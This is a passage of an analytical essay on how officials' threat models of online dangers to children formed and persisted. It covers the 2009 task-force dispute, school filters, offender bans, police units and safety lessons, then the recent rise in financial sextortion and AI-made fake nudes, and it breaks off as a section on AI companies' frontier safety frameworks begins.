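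MySpace and Facebook did have a conflict of interest, because they would have had to pay for age checks and would probably have lost users over them. But the attorneys general had accepted this conflict at the start, when they signed an agreement under which MySpace would organize the task force. Aristotle and IDology, which rejected the findings, sold age checks and stood to gain if the attorneys general required them. Sentinel, another seller, welcomed the findings and said it had always refused to sell age checks to sites where adults and minors mix, but it had an interest too, because it supplied the software MySpace used to find sex offenders.

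These interests give more reason to doubt the verdict about tools than the findings about risk, which rested largely on studies that Congress, NCMEC and the Justice Department had funded. Even on tools, the members agreed more than the quarrel suggests. Stephen Balkam of the Family Online Safety Institute wrote that nobody in the group had argued for a government mandate.

boyd gave her own account of the dispute many years later, in *Protect Elders! Ban Television!!* (2024). She writes that one attorney general, whom she does not name, yelled at her to "go find different data." A reporter for *Frontline*, the public-television documentary series, told her that someone had encouraged an investigation into whether she was falsifying data to defend technology companies. The reporter concluded that she was not, and the story never ran. boyd came to believe that her real job had been to prove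 that age verification was the solution.

This is one participant's memory of a bitter argument. The January 2008 agreement supports her last point, though, since it called for identity tools and did not mention measuring risk. Palfrey also said in 2009 that this was "the meanest" of all the things he had done as a researcher.

### What changed after 2009

Officials gave more attention to harm by peers, but only partly because of the report. Facebook had signed its own agreement with the attorneys general in May 2008, eight months before the report, and its 40 safeguards covered cyberbullying as well as predators (Collier, 2008, *Age verification not the 'killer app'*). Congress had also created a federal working group on online safety before the report, and Collier and MySpace's former security chief became its co-chairs. The group finished its work in 2010 and recommended teaching online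 citizenship and media literacy alongside conventional safety lessons, according to HuffPost's *Final report of the Online Safety Technology Working Group*.

In April 2013 the National Association of Attorneys General and Facebook launched a joint campaign of privacy advice for parents. The association's president, Douglas Gansler of Maryland, appeared in an announcement with Sheryl Sandberg, a senior Facebook executive. Collier called this significant progress, because a few years earlier the attorneys general had been threatening to sue MySpace. But the campaign is weak evidence that the attorneys general had accepted the task force's findings. The association had a new president, and its members could join a campaign about privacy settings without retracting what they had said about predators.

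By then Collier was also qualifying the report's main message. She noted that newer research found at least 70% of American teenagers had never experienced cyberbullying. Bullying could be the most common serious problem even if most teenagers never experienced it, and people who repeated only "bullying is the biggest threat" risked exaggerating that danger too. Meanwhile, age verification returned to state legislatures, and boyd wrote her account in response to a Utah law that barred minors from social media without a parent's permission.

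### Why the evidence did not persuade

Much of the argument was about records the researchers did not have. MySpace held information about what offenders did on its site, and the attorneys general held the arrest files, which boyd said she was "publicly begging" them to release. While those records were closed, Blumenthal could reasonably call the research inadequate, and Collier could reasonably reply that Blumenthal was the one who could provide the missing data.

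Better data might not have changed officials' minds. An elected attorney general who warns of predators loses little if few appear, but he may lose his office if he reassures parents and a predator then murders a girl. False alarms mostly harm teenagers, most of whom cannot vote. boyd argued that exaggerated warnings damage teenagers' trust in adults, because teenagers can see that the danger their parents describe is not there.

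Accepting the report also meant giving up a remedy the attorneys general had promoted in public for more than two years, with little to announce in its place. Blumenthal used the part that helped his case, saying that the report "identifies 40 technologies that can make sites safer now," a stronger claim than the technology board had made for them. The 2013 campaign was easier to support because it gave the attorneys general something to launch.

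The two sides might have avoided part of the dispute by deciding in January 2008 what evidence about children would count for or against age checks. Their agreement called for objective criteria for judging tools, which Aristotle fairly complained that the task force never produced, but it left the question of evidence open. They could have chosen a measure in advance, such as the share of arrests in which a real victim had first met the offender on a social network, and opened the files needed to calculate it. An attorney general would then have found it harder to dismiss a low figure as outdated, and the task force would have had to accept a high one.

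## How laws, budgets and school lessons kept the model in place

By the time the attorneys general rejected the task force's findings in 2009, Congress, the police and the schools had been acting for years on fears about strangers and the internet. Most of what they had set up would have continued even if the attorneys general had accepted the findings, because officials renew filter contracts and police grants on a schedule and seldom have to read the latest research on who harms children before doing so.

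### A test for lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a threat model persists because laws, budgets, jobs and habits depend on it, regardless of the evidence. A measure can also last because it works, as smoke alarms do. To tell the two cases apart, it helps to ask whether the measure would survive if someone showed that the claim behind it was false, and whether anyone has the job of checking that claim.

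Suppose a town hires a night watchman after a run of burglaries, and the police later discover that the thief was a cleaner with a key. It is lock-in if the council renews the watchman's contract every January because the money is already in the budget and nobody has to report to it on burglaries. If he has turned out to be good at spotting fires, the town was still wrong about the burglar but now has a different reason to keep him, and the council should ask whether that reason justifies his salary.

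### Filters in schools and libraries

Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) in 2000. It covers schools and libraries that receive federal discounts on internet access through the E-rate program. According to the Federal Communications Commission's guide *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, these schools and libraries must certify that they block obscene pictures and child pornography and, on computers that minors use, pictures harmful to minors.

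The filters addressed the 1995 worry that children would come across pornography. The fear of predators is easier to see in the written safety policy the law also requires, which must cover children's safety in email and chatrooms and the unauthorized disclosure of their personal information.

CIPA does fairly well on the first question. Unwanted pornography was a real and common experience for young internet users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Congress had also ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to evaluate the filters. NTIA's *Children's Internet Protection Act, Pub. L. 106-554, Study of Technology Protection Measures* (2003) concluded that the available products could meet most of schools' needs, and recommended that vendors offer training and that Congress widen the definition of approved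 technologies. But Congress had asked only about schools' needs, and a filter can meet those without reducing harm to children.

Two decades later, USAC's *CIPA*, a page from the company that administers E-rate, still lists the certification as a condition of the discounts. A school that dropped its filter would lose money, but nobody pays it to find out what the filter achieves.

Congress did bring the law closer to the evidence with the Protecting Children in the 21st Century Act of 2008, which required E-rate schools to teach pupils about social networks, chatrooms and cyberbullying. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Provides Guidance for Schools* (2012) set July 1, 2012 as the deadline, twelve years after the first national survey found that most online harassers were minors. Congress added the new topic without removing any of the old ones, and the FCC's guide lists no duty to check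 whether the lessons work.

### The Deleting Online Predators Act

In July 2006 the House debated the bill to keep minors off social networking sites and chatrooms at schools and libraries. The bill would have amended the section of law that already contained the filtering rules. This was convenient because the discounts gave Congress leverage over schools, but it limited the bill to school and library computers.

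In the debate printed in the Congressional Record, Fred Upton, who managed the bill on the floor, cited "one in five" and 50,000 predators. The sponsor, Michael Fitzpatrick, cited *Dateline*'s stings and the growth in tips about child pornography, from 3,267 in 1998 to 106,119 in 2004, although blocking MySpace in a library would do little about people who trade such images. Mark Kirk, a coauthor of the bill, described two teachers accused of using school computers to arrange to molest students. But a teacher does not need MySpace to reach his own students, and the bill let schools switch off the block for adults.

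Bart Stupak, a Democrat who opposed the bill, said the committee had held six hearings with 38 witnesses, none of whom had mentioned online exploitation as a problem at schools or libraries. He expected the bill to push children toward unsupervised computers. The American Library Association said it would most hurt children without internet access at home.

Several members who thought the bill useless voted for it anyway. John Dingell called it a "political placebo" and said he would hold his nose and vote yes. Edward Markey listed its flaws but promised his vote to move the process along. The bill passed by 410 votes to 15 (Ramasastry, 2006, *Why the Delete Online Predators Act Won't Delete Predatory Behavior*). The bill's leaders had rewritten it without a committee session to amend it, so the members responsible for checking it had no chance to do so. It then stalled, and ProPublica's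 *H.R.5319* records no major action after July 27. Kirk introduced a new version in February 2007, which did not become law.

The bill did not become law because the Senate did not act on it, which left open whether the idea was sound. As Stupak pointed out, many schools were already blocking MySpace on their own. They could continue to do so without a federal finding about predators.

### Registered offenders and Facebook

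In 2008 North Carolina made it a felony for a registered sex offender to use a commercial social networking site that admitted minors. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the law applied to about 20,000 people, and the state prosecuted more than 1,000 of them. One was Lester Packingham, who had pleaded guilty to a crime against a 13-year-old girl when he was 21. Eight years later he thanked God on Facebook for the dismissal of a traffic ticket. A police officer searching for violations found the post, and a court convicted Packingham. The state never alleged that he had contacted a minor or done anything else wrong online.

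Registered offenders were only 4% of those arrested in 2006 for crimes against actual young people, although legislators had assumed that known offenders used these sites to find victims. If the same share held for the roughly 615 arrests in which the offender had met the child online, about 25 of those arrested nationwide would have been registered offenders. North Carolina, with 3% of the population, would expect fewer than one a year. Police never hear about most of these crimes, and a ban might prevent some. But even if the state's true number were twenty times higher, it would be about 15 a year, compared with more than 100 prosecutions a year for using a website.

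The law was also poorly matched to its purpose. It exempted websites that provided only one service, such as a chatroom, so a registered offender could lawfully use a stand-alone chatroom. Yet among offenders arrested in 2006, more had still met their victims in chatrooms than on social networks.

The Supreme Court struck the law down in June 2017. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that the state had not shown it needed so broad a ban to keep offenders away from children. All eight justices who took part agreed the law was invalid. North Carolina and 13 other states had argued, among other things, that sex offenders reoffend at notoriously high rates. *Briefing the Supreme Court* (Hamilton, 2017) examined that claim before the ruling. The Association for the Treatment of Sexual Abusers, which represents professionals who treat offenders, told the justices in its *Amicus Brief*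 that blanket bans do not prevent offenses and make it harder for offenders to rejoin society, according to a summary of the brief.

In this case the courts did have to check the state's reasoning, but only because the ban restricted speech. Packingham could therefore make the state justify the ban, though it took until nine years after the law passed. A parent whose child sits through a useless safety lesson has no similar right to challenge it. The Court also assumed that states could pass narrower laws against contacting a minor or using a website to gather information about one. The arrest evidence supports the concern about contact much better than the one about gathering information.

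### The police task forces

The federal government began funding specialist police units, the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, before the first national survey. The PROTECT Our Children Act of 2008 made them a permanent program and authorized up to $60 million a year for the first five years.

A special unit's work can produce the evidence used to justify its budget. In 2006 Upton twice told the House that the FBI's caseload of online predators had grown by more than 2,000% in ten years. Some of that growth must have come from the spread of the internet, but a caseload also grows when an agency assigns more agents and opens more undercover accounts. Undercover operations accounted for nearly all the growth in arrests of online predators between 2000 and 2006, but a legislator who saw only the total could have concluded that the units needed more money.

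Defenders of the task forces reasonably reply that an investigator who can identify a man in a chatroom can also identify one who trades abuse images or threatens to publish a boy's nude picture. Even in the first study year, 55% of arrests for internet-related sex crimes against minors were for image crimes or involved offenders the child already knew. The later growth in arrests of known offenders came after years of investigator training. These figures cover all police, so they don't show how much the task forces contributed, but the money probably paid for some useful work outside the stranger-predator model.

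Because the task forces find real offenders, they would and should survive even if the claim that most offenders are strangers were disproved. But that doesn't justify any particular division of their time. A detective who spends the year posing as a 13-year-old in chatrooms is not working on the case of a girl whose stepfather takes pictures of her, and a police chief can't tell from arrest totals alone which work would protect more children.

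### What the safeguards could reach

| Safeguard | What it could reach | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| School and library filters | Sexual pictures on those computers | Home computers and phones; cruelty between classmates |
| Deleting Online Predators Act (never law) | Contact through social sites at school or in a library | The same contact at home, where most solicitations arrived |
| North Carolina's ban | Registered offenders on social networks | Offenders with no record, who were most of those arrested; all minors |
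| Police task forces | Adults who approach children, trade abuse images or abuse children they know | Harassment that is not a crime; abuse that nobody reports |
| Lessons about strangers | Teenagers who might trust someone unknown | Pressure from a boyfriend, coach or relative |

A 15-year-old girl's former boyfriend might send her nude picture to their classmates from his phone. The school filter would not cover his phone, he would not be on a registry, and her safety lesson would have been about men in chatrooms. Of the measures in the table, criminal law is the most likely to reach this harm, but the police would be using laws written for adults who trade images of abuse. Under some of those laws, the girl herself would have committed an offense by taking the picture. The Crimes against Children Research Center summarizes a survey of state prosecutors who had handled such cases between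 minors. About a third had filed charges in at least one case, and a small number of cases ended with a young person on the sex-offender registry.

Only the police row of the table covers harm by acquaintances, the kind that victims described most often in the 2021 survey. A coach who texts a player, or a cousin who asks for a picture, does not need a public profile to find her. No federal rule in the table addressed harassment by other children until the 2012 deadline.

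### What evaluations of the lessons found

Police also taught internet safety. In 2010, 47% of young internet users said they had attended a safety program run by law enforcement in the past year, up from 21% in 2005. Jones, Mitchell and Walsh (2012) report these figures in *Evaluation of Internet Child Safety Materials Used by ICAC Task Forces*, a study funded by the Justice Department. They conclude that the lessons spread so quickly that much of the material was in use before anyone had done substantial research on the problems it addressed.

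The researchers compared 16 lessons from four well-established programs with a checklist of what works in other kinds of prevention, such as drug education. Most lessons gave students no skill to practice, and only one included role-play. Lessons on solicitation and predators included an average of two out of seven research-based messages, and those on cyberbullying included three out of eight. The researchers wrote the list of messages themselves, so the scores partly measure agreement with their own work. But the advice "Don't share or post personal information online" was among the most common in a wider sample of 33 lessons, years after the 2005 survey had found that posting such details did not by itself predict aggressive solicitation.

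They also surveyed 91 police presenters. The main topic of the latest talk was predators for 38% and harassment for 28%. Four out of five used materials they had made themselves, and 86% gave a single session. Among 139 school staff, 39% thought cyberbullying was the most important topic and 7% chose predators. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two groups answered different questions and the researchers recruited the school staff through email lists, several of them for librarians. Schools might also sensibly ask police to talk about crime and leave bullying to teachers. It is more worrying that only about one presenter in ten updated the talk from the publications or websites of established research centers, though 62% said they regularly added research findings.

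David Finkelhor, who had led the first national survey, urged educators in 2012 to stop "wasting millions of dollars" on lessons that nobody had evaluated, according to NetFamilyNews. In *Youth Internet Safety Education*, Finkelhor, Walsh and colleagues (2022) compared 12 programs with the research on six online harms and still found a mismatch, above all on sexual exploitation and sexting. Warnings about "people you meet online" could mislead children about abuse by people they knew, and could fail with teenagers who no longer saw a man they had met online as a stranger. Lessons on sexting relied on the threat of prosecution, and nobody had evaluated whether that helped. The review's examples of common warnings come from a 2009 source, so some programs may have improved since.

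Finkelhor and colleagues recommend adding internet content to programs that already have a record of success. The strongest case for this is bullying, where a combined analysis of evaluations found that school programs cut online victimization by about 15%. Most of those programs dealt with bullying in general, and online and offline bullying often involve the same children. One study linked two-thirds of online harassment episodes to events offline. To prevent sexual exploitation, Finkelhor and colleagues favor teaching about relationships and sex, including why a much older partner is a risk. But they concede that influencing teenagers' sexual behavior has always been difficult and that some schools and parents do not want to discuss the subject. These obstacles are one reason the stranger warning lasted.

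Rigorous testing of online safety lessons came late. In the 2018–19 school year, researchers ran a randomized trial of Google's lessons in 14 elementary schools. Pupils who took the lessons learned terms such as "catfishing" (posing as someone else online) and felt more confident about handling problems. But they were no more likely to protect their privacy or ask a parent for help, and no less likely to harass others. The sample was small, and many of the children were too young to post much, so the trial could have missed modest effects. *A systematic review of school‐based interventions to promote digital resilience in children* (Halliwell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found something similar across 15 programs. Most taught children to recognize risks, but few taught them how to recover after something had gone wrong, which is the help the girl whose picture is already circulating would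 need.

The school lessons meet both parts of the test more clearly than any other measure. Schools kept teaching them for years despite evidence against some of their central advice, and for most of that time nobody had to check them.

### What parents feared

Parents' fear gave schools and legislators a further reason to continue. Finkelhor and colleagues observe that parents' and teachers' concern about cyberbullying can help persuade schools to adopt a program. The same must have applied to concern about predators, and a program that addresses parents' fears can spread without proof that it works.

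boyd and Hargittai, in *Connected and Concerned*, begin from the gap between fear and harm. Parents and lawmakers, they write, often respond to safety concerns by enacting restrictions, with little regard for how far parental concern differs from actual harm. What their own data show is that parents' fears also vary with race and ethnicity, income, political ideology and whether the family lives in a metropolitan area. Worry may partly follow from bad experiences, but if the danger alone determined it, family background would matter less. A legislator who takes the most worried parents in his district as a guide to the danger may therefore be measuring something else. These findings don't show that any given parent is wrong, since danger may also differ between communities.

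The fear of strangers lasted after cyberbullying became familiar. For *An Exploratory Study Into the Negotiation of Cyber-Security Within the Family Home* (2020), Muir and Joinson interviewed 13 families in southwest England in 2018 and 2019. Six of the 14 parents raised stranger danger and six raised cyberbullying. So few volunteers cannot represent British parents, but the result suggests that the newer worry had not replaced the older one.

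### The newer laws on age and design

In 2024 Florida restricted social media accounts for children under 16, and it defined the platforms it covers partly by features such as endless scrolling and push notifications. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. These laws rest mainly on a different threat model, in which the company causes the harm, all its young users are potential victims, and the method is a product that holds their attention or shows them harmful material. Predators still come up in the debates, but the case for an age limit doesn't depend on the stranger-predator model.

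In 2008 the attorneys general wanted age checks to stop men from approaching children, and legislators now want them to keep children out of some sites. This answers one of the old objections, because adults who use those sites want to prove their age. The task force members' worries about privacy, borrowed identities and teenagers who have few other places to find support still apply.

The claim behind the new laws is also in dispute. *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms*, published by Techdirt, a website that opposes many such laws, quotes boyd's argument that whether social media harms teenagers and whether it can be risky for them are different questions. She compares it to a busy street, which is risky but which parents teach their children to cross. She adds that researchers have consistently found bullying to be more frequent and more severe at school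 than on social media, and that writing a particular design into law could backfire. Her analogy is weaker where a company profits from keeping children exposed to the risk. It also depends on lessons that work, and internet safety lessons have a poor record, although she, like Finkelhor and colleagues, points to broader social and emotional programs.

Australia's law at least requires an independent review within two years of the start of the age limit. The United States has also begun to address harms that the older safeguards missed. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime for anyone, whether a classmate or a stranger, to publish someone's intimate images without consent, including fakes made with AI. It also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

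Advice based on peer harm can go out of date too. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *From Social to Parasocial Media*, a 2026 post, notes that for twenty years much online safety advice has relied on lessons such as "be kind," which assume that people mostly interact online with others they know. Teenagers now spend much of their time watching videos by people they have never met. The post suggests that this has made it easier for strangers to reach them again.

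## Extortion by strangers and the limits of the corrected picture

By about 2010, researchers had replaced the stranger-predator model with a better-supported picture, in which most of the danger came from peers, acquaintances and men who did not hide that they were adults, and most victims were girls. Around 2022, criminals began blackmailing large numbers of teenage boys they had never met, and the corrected picture fit this crime almost as poorly as the old one.

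### Strangers who want money

Sextortion means threatening to share a sexual image of someone unless the victim gives in to a demand. In the older cases, the extorter was often a boyfriend who wanted to stop a girl from leaving him, or a man who wanted more pictures. In financial sextortion, the extorter wants money. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by NCMEC and Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, analyzed reports that NCMEC's CyberTipline received between 2020 and 2023. Typically, the offender posed as another young person, obtained a sexual picture from a teenage boy and threatened to send it to the boy's family or friends unless he paid. According to Thorn's summary, 90% of the victims identified were boys aged 14 to 17, and 47% of the reports had links to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire.

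Many of these offenders work in organized groups. In July 2024, Meta removed about 63,000 Nigerian accounts connected with the scam. About 20 people ran 2,500 of them, according to Michigan Public's *Meta takes down thousands of Instagram and Facebook accounts linked to sextortion* (2024). DW reported that, according to Meta, the accounts mainly targeted adult men and most attempts failed. A man in the first arrest study might spend weeks winning one girl's trust, but a group like this can approach thousands of people and profit if a few pay.

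The offender is usually too far away to touch his victim, but the blackmail can still lead to suicide. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who took their own lives because of it, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

### What NCMEC has counted

NCMEC began tracking financial sextortion in 2022. It received 26,718 reports in 2023, according to its *Where is Sextortion Happening?* (2024). NCMEC (2026) counted more than 36,000 for 2024 and more than 50,000 for 2025, or 137 a day.

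NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) shows the steepest rise, with reports increasing 70%, from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these figures from the yearly totals gives a rough count for the second half of each year.

| Period | Reports of financial sextortion |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 13,842 |
| July–December 2024 | about 22,000 |
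| January–June 2025 | 23,593 |
| July–December 2025 | about 26,000 |

Most of the growth happened in the middle of 2024, and reports rose by only about a fifth over the following year. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, requires online companies to report the enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion. Before, they only had to report images of abuse. The timing suggests that the law caused part of the jump, but we can't tell how much from timing alone, and offenders may also have been more active.

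British figures are useful because they don't depend on American law or on what companies detect. Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. It received 394 reports of sextortion in 2025, up 23% on the year before, and 98% came from boys, according to The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026). The 2026 count passed that total before the year was over, according to *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The numbers are small, and reports also rise as more children hear of the service, but the figures suggest that the crime itself is still growing, at closer to 20% a year than 70%. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder to stop* (2026) concluded in November that companies'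 recent changes had not stopped the surge in the United States.

### Why reports are a poor count of victims

The REPORT Act had a much clearer effect on reports of another crime, child sex trafficking. Online companies filed 8,480 of these reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase directly to the law. Companies were reporting cases that they had previously been free to leave out, and it is very unlikely that trafficking itself became twelve times as common in two years.

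A single company can have a similar effect. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that involved both child sexual exploitation and generative AI. Amazon's AI service filed 1.1 million of them after checking the data it used to train its models, and none of these contained information that could help anyone find an offender or a victim. The 1.5 million total therefore mostly reflects one company's checks on its own data rather than a number of crimes. Five companies file more than three-quarters of all CyberTipline reports, so a change in one company's software can move the total for every kind of crime.

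Some victims also appear more than once. A boy might report the same blackmail to every platform the offender used, and Thorn and NCMEC did not try to remove such duplicates. A single offender can account for far more reports. If each of the 2,500 accounts in Meta's network had led to one report about a child, some 20 people would have produced 5% of the 2025 total. There would still be 2,500 victims, but arresting those 20 people would be a more promising remedy than one would guess from the total.

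Reports can exaggerate how fast sextortion is growing and still fall far short of the number of victims. Many victims are too ashamed to tell anyone, and NCMEC has found offenders moving conversations more quickly to encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing. About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17. If 6% of them have experienced sextortion, a low estimate among recent surveys, that is more than a million people. NCMEC received just over 80,000 reports of sextortion of every kind in 2025, from all over the world.

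### Surveys before and after 2022

Earlier studies mostly found that victims knew the person threatening them. Wolak and Finkelhor, in *Sextortion*, surveyed 1,631 people aged 18 to 25 who had been targets. Of these, 83% were women and girls, most knew the extorter offline, and only 9% had faced a demand for money. Ray and Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, reviewed 24 studies published from 2016 to 2023 and concluded that extorters were more likely to be partners or other known people than strangers. Intimate partners were also the largest group in the 2021 survey by Finkelhor and colleagues.

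By contrast, Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) found that 61% of victims knew the extorter only online and 36% knew the extorter offline. Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, and 285 of them had experienced sextortion as minors. Thorn sees the result as a shift toward online offenders and notes that a recent Australian survey found a similar split.

Wolak and Finkelhor recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements for victims, while Thorn surveyed a general sample. A woman whose former boyfriend had threatened her for months may well be more likely to answer such an advertisement than a boy who blocked a scammer after ten minutes. That alone could make extorters whom the victims already knew look more common in Wolak and Finkelhor's older survey.

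The arrival of male victims of financial sextortion does not by itself explain the difference. In Thorn's sample, boys were about as likely as girls to know the extorter offline (37% and 36%). Among victims who knew the extorter only online, 25% had faced a demand for money, compared with 17% of those who knew the extorter offline. The other online-only extorters most often wanted more pictures or a meeting.

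Not all victims of online-only extorters considered them strangers. Among these victims, 22% described the person as a friend or someone from school, 14% described them as a current or former partner, and 30% thought the person was under 18. Nearly half (45%) suspected a false identity. So Thorn's 61% includes both blackmailers abroad and a boy whom a girl met in a game and dated online for a month.

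Claims about how common sextortion has become are even less reliable. Paul Raffile, an intelligence analyst, told a Children and Screens webinar in September 2025 that older surveys had found that 1% to 3% of people were victims, while a newer one by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had found 23%, "like a tenfold increase." But Snap (2024) surveyed 6,004 people aged 13 to 24 in six countries, so many of them were adults. The next year, Snap classed 49% of respondents as "potential targets," a group that included anyone who had shared an intimate image in the past three months, even if no one had misused it. Raffile also compared 36,000 reports in 2024 with 139 in 2021, but NCMEC did not begin tracking the crime until 2022.

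Thorn's own surveys show how much the method matters.

| | 2023 | Autumn 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,040 aged 9–17 | 1,200 aged 13–20 | 1,003 aged 9–17 |
| Victims of sextortion, all ages surveyed | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| Victims of sextortion, ages 13–17 | about 8% | 20% | 6% |
| Share of victims facing a demand for money | about 26% | 22% | 16% |

The 2025 figures come from Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Each survey asked almost the same question, whether this had *ever* happened, so the true share of teenagers cannot plausibly have more than doubled and then fallen by two-thirds in little over a year. When the 24% appeared, Thorn suggested that sextortion had probably grown, but also noted that the question came near the start of that survey and at the end of the 2023 one. The 2025 result makes the question's position look much more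 important. Thorn now advises against comparing the samples.

The 2023 and 2025 surveys are the most alike. Between them, the share of respondents who were victims fell slightly, while NCMEC's reports of financial sextortion nearly doubled. The fall is weak evidence against a rise in victimization, because the 2025 question defined a sexual image more narrowly and fewer than 50 respondents were victims, but it does not support a tenfold increase.

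The best evidence of a real change comes from NCMEC's files. In its sextortion reports from 2013 to 2016, 78% of the children were girls and 7% of the offenders wanted money. In the later reports that Thorn and NCMEC analyzed, nearly all the victims identified were boys and more than two-thirds of the cases appeared to be about money. Changes in detection could have exaggerated this reversal but probably don't explain all of it, especially since British children's own reports show the same pattern. Organized extortion of boys by strangers is therefore new and serious. It is much less certain that strangers now outnumber the partners and schoolmates who commit sextortion, and reports can't settle the question because platforms are less likely to learn of a girl's former boyfriend than of a scam network.

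### Groups that coerce children into hurting themselves

NCMEC has also warned about violent online groups whose members befriend children and then force them to hurt themselves or others, sometimes on camera. Unlike blackmailers, these offenders aim to cause harm, according to *A New Online Threat* (Gallagher, 2026), a summary of research by Thorn.

NCMEC received 508 reports of this kind in the first half of 2024, 1,093 in the first half of 2025 and more than 3,000 in all of 2025. It attributes the increase mainly to better reporting by companies. The numbers are small next to those for financial sextortion, but NCMEC finds these cases especially worrying because the harm is so extreme.

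Gallagher reports that young people drive many of these cases. An offender may thus be both a stranger and a peer, a combination that the stranger-predator model and the corrected picture both largely left out. The victims, like the girls in the early arrest cases, may feel attached to the people hurting them. One mother told NCMEC that a group member had made her daughter injure herself and then told the girl they loved her, and that the girl replied that she loved them too.

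Demands for self-harm also come from extorters outside such groups. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 9% of sextortion victims said the extorter had wanted them to hurt themselves, as did 11% of those who knew the extorter offline. Victims may also harm themselves without any such demand. Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025) reports that one victim in seven harmed themselves as a result of the experience.

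### Fake pictures made by classmates

While strangers were taking up blackmail, AI tools gave pupils a new way to hurt their classmates. A pupil can turn an ordinary photograph of a girl in his class into a realistic nude. NCMEC says that pupils often do this as a prank, that the victims are mostly girls, and that the effect on them is devastating.

In Thorn's late 2025 survey, 4% of teenagers (about 26 of 657) said someone had made such a picture of them, and 2% said they had made one of someone else. The 4% figure is probably too low, since a girl may never learn that a picture exists, and 13% of the teenagers were unsure whether they had seen a fake nude of another young person. Boys were more likely than girls to report being victims (5% against 2%), the reverse of NCMEC's impression, but a difference of a few people in one survey is weak evidence.

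The corrected picture covered part of this harm, since researchers had for years urged adults to worry about peers and the sharing of images. But they could not have foreseen that a girl who had never taken a nude picture could become the subject of one. Lessons that tell pupils not to send such pictures don't protect her, and the boy who needs the lesson may think he is joking.

Extorters can use the same tools. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 13% of sextortion victims said the offender had used an AI-made picture of them, and NCMEC warns that offenders increasingly make such pictures from photographs on social media or on school and community pages. The old advice never to post a photograph therefore makes more sense now than it did in 2006, when the evidence was against it. Following it would still protect only some children, because a school or a friend may post photographs of them.

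### Were the attorneys general right?

Financial sextortion gives some support to the attorneys general who rejected the Harvard task force's findings in 2009. Strangers with false names now prey on teenagers on social networks, much as Blumenthal warned, and some of the victims have died. Even imperfect versions of the identity checks the attorneys general wanted would make it harder for 20 people to run 2,500 accounts. Researchers who kept repeating that strangers were a small part of the problem might have been slower to notice these strangers than officials who watched for them because they cared more about the worst outcomes than the most common ones.

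But the attorneys general relied on specific claims about strangers, and some of those claims have held up better than others. Abduction has not become common. NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, and just over 800 of them described an offender traveling to meet a child. That is close to the rough count of 785 cases that NCMEC's president gave for 1999, although the two counts come from such different sources that the similarity may be a coincidence.

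The claim about young children has not come true for financial sextortion either, since its known victims are mostly 14 to 17. In Thorn's 2024 survey, which covered all kinds of sextortion, one victim in six was 12 or younger when first extorted. But 43% of these children knew the extorter offline, compared with 28% of victims first extorted at 16 or 17.

The claim that offenders pose as teenagers has held up best. Few of those arrested in 2000 had done so, but it is the usual approach in financial sextortion. Even so, a boy who had learned that the "teenager" in a chatroom might be a 40-year-old man who wanted sex would have been only partly prepared for sextortion. He would have known to doubt the girl's age, but he might still have thought that such men went after girls, and he would not have expected a demand for money.

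The measures officials built around the old model would not have helped him much. American sex-offender registries do not list a blackmailer in Nigeria who has no American conviction, and police officers posing as 13-year-old girls are unlikely to attract people who want money from boys.

In the earlier example, a town fitted stronger doors against strangers when most of its thieves had keys. If a gang abroad then starts cheating residents by telephone, the new thieves are strangers, but the town was still wrong about the earlier thefts, and its new doors don't stop the calls. Similarly, the attorneys general were right that the danger from strangers could be grave and that old studies could mislead, but neither point makes their 2009 account correct, because the 2006 arrests were already evidence against most of it.

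### How the corrected picture aged

The corrected picture was accurate for the years it described, but it went out of date because offenders found a new way to make money, and the people who relied on it had no quick way to find out. The respondents in the 2021 survey were at least 18, so their childhoods had ended before the wave of financial sextortion began. Ray and Henry searched for studies in August 2023 and published their review in September 2024. A teacher who read it that month would have learned, correctly, that most studies found that victims knew their extorters. By then NCMEC had been tracking the blackmail of boys by strangers for more than two years.

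Teenagers' beliefs were also out of date. Thorn asked young people who had not been victims why they thought it could not happen to them, and a 17-year-old boy answered, "I don't think males are often the target of this." He would have been right on the evidence from 2016. Only a third of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had heard the word "sextortion."

NCMEC's reports are a flawed count, but they showed the change before surveys did. Someone who looked only at the reports, however, would now think that girls are rarely victims, although Thorn found that 19% of teenage boys and 21% of teenage girls had been. Schools could easily make this mistake by rewriting a lesson around foreign blackmailers, which would leave out the girl whose former boyfriend threatens to share her picture. The new lesson would also become outdated if offenders changed their methods again. Some of the newest worries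 involve no human offender. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 11% of the minors who had used an AI chatbot had held flirtatious, romantic or sexual conversations with it.

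## How AI threat models are set and revised

A teenager who grows attached to a chatbot can be harmed without any human offender. The companies that build the most capable AI models have adjusted their products to reduce this kind of harm, but their formal rules on dangerous capabilities deal with much larger events, such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus. Each company publishes these rules in a frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

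### The dangers in the frameworks

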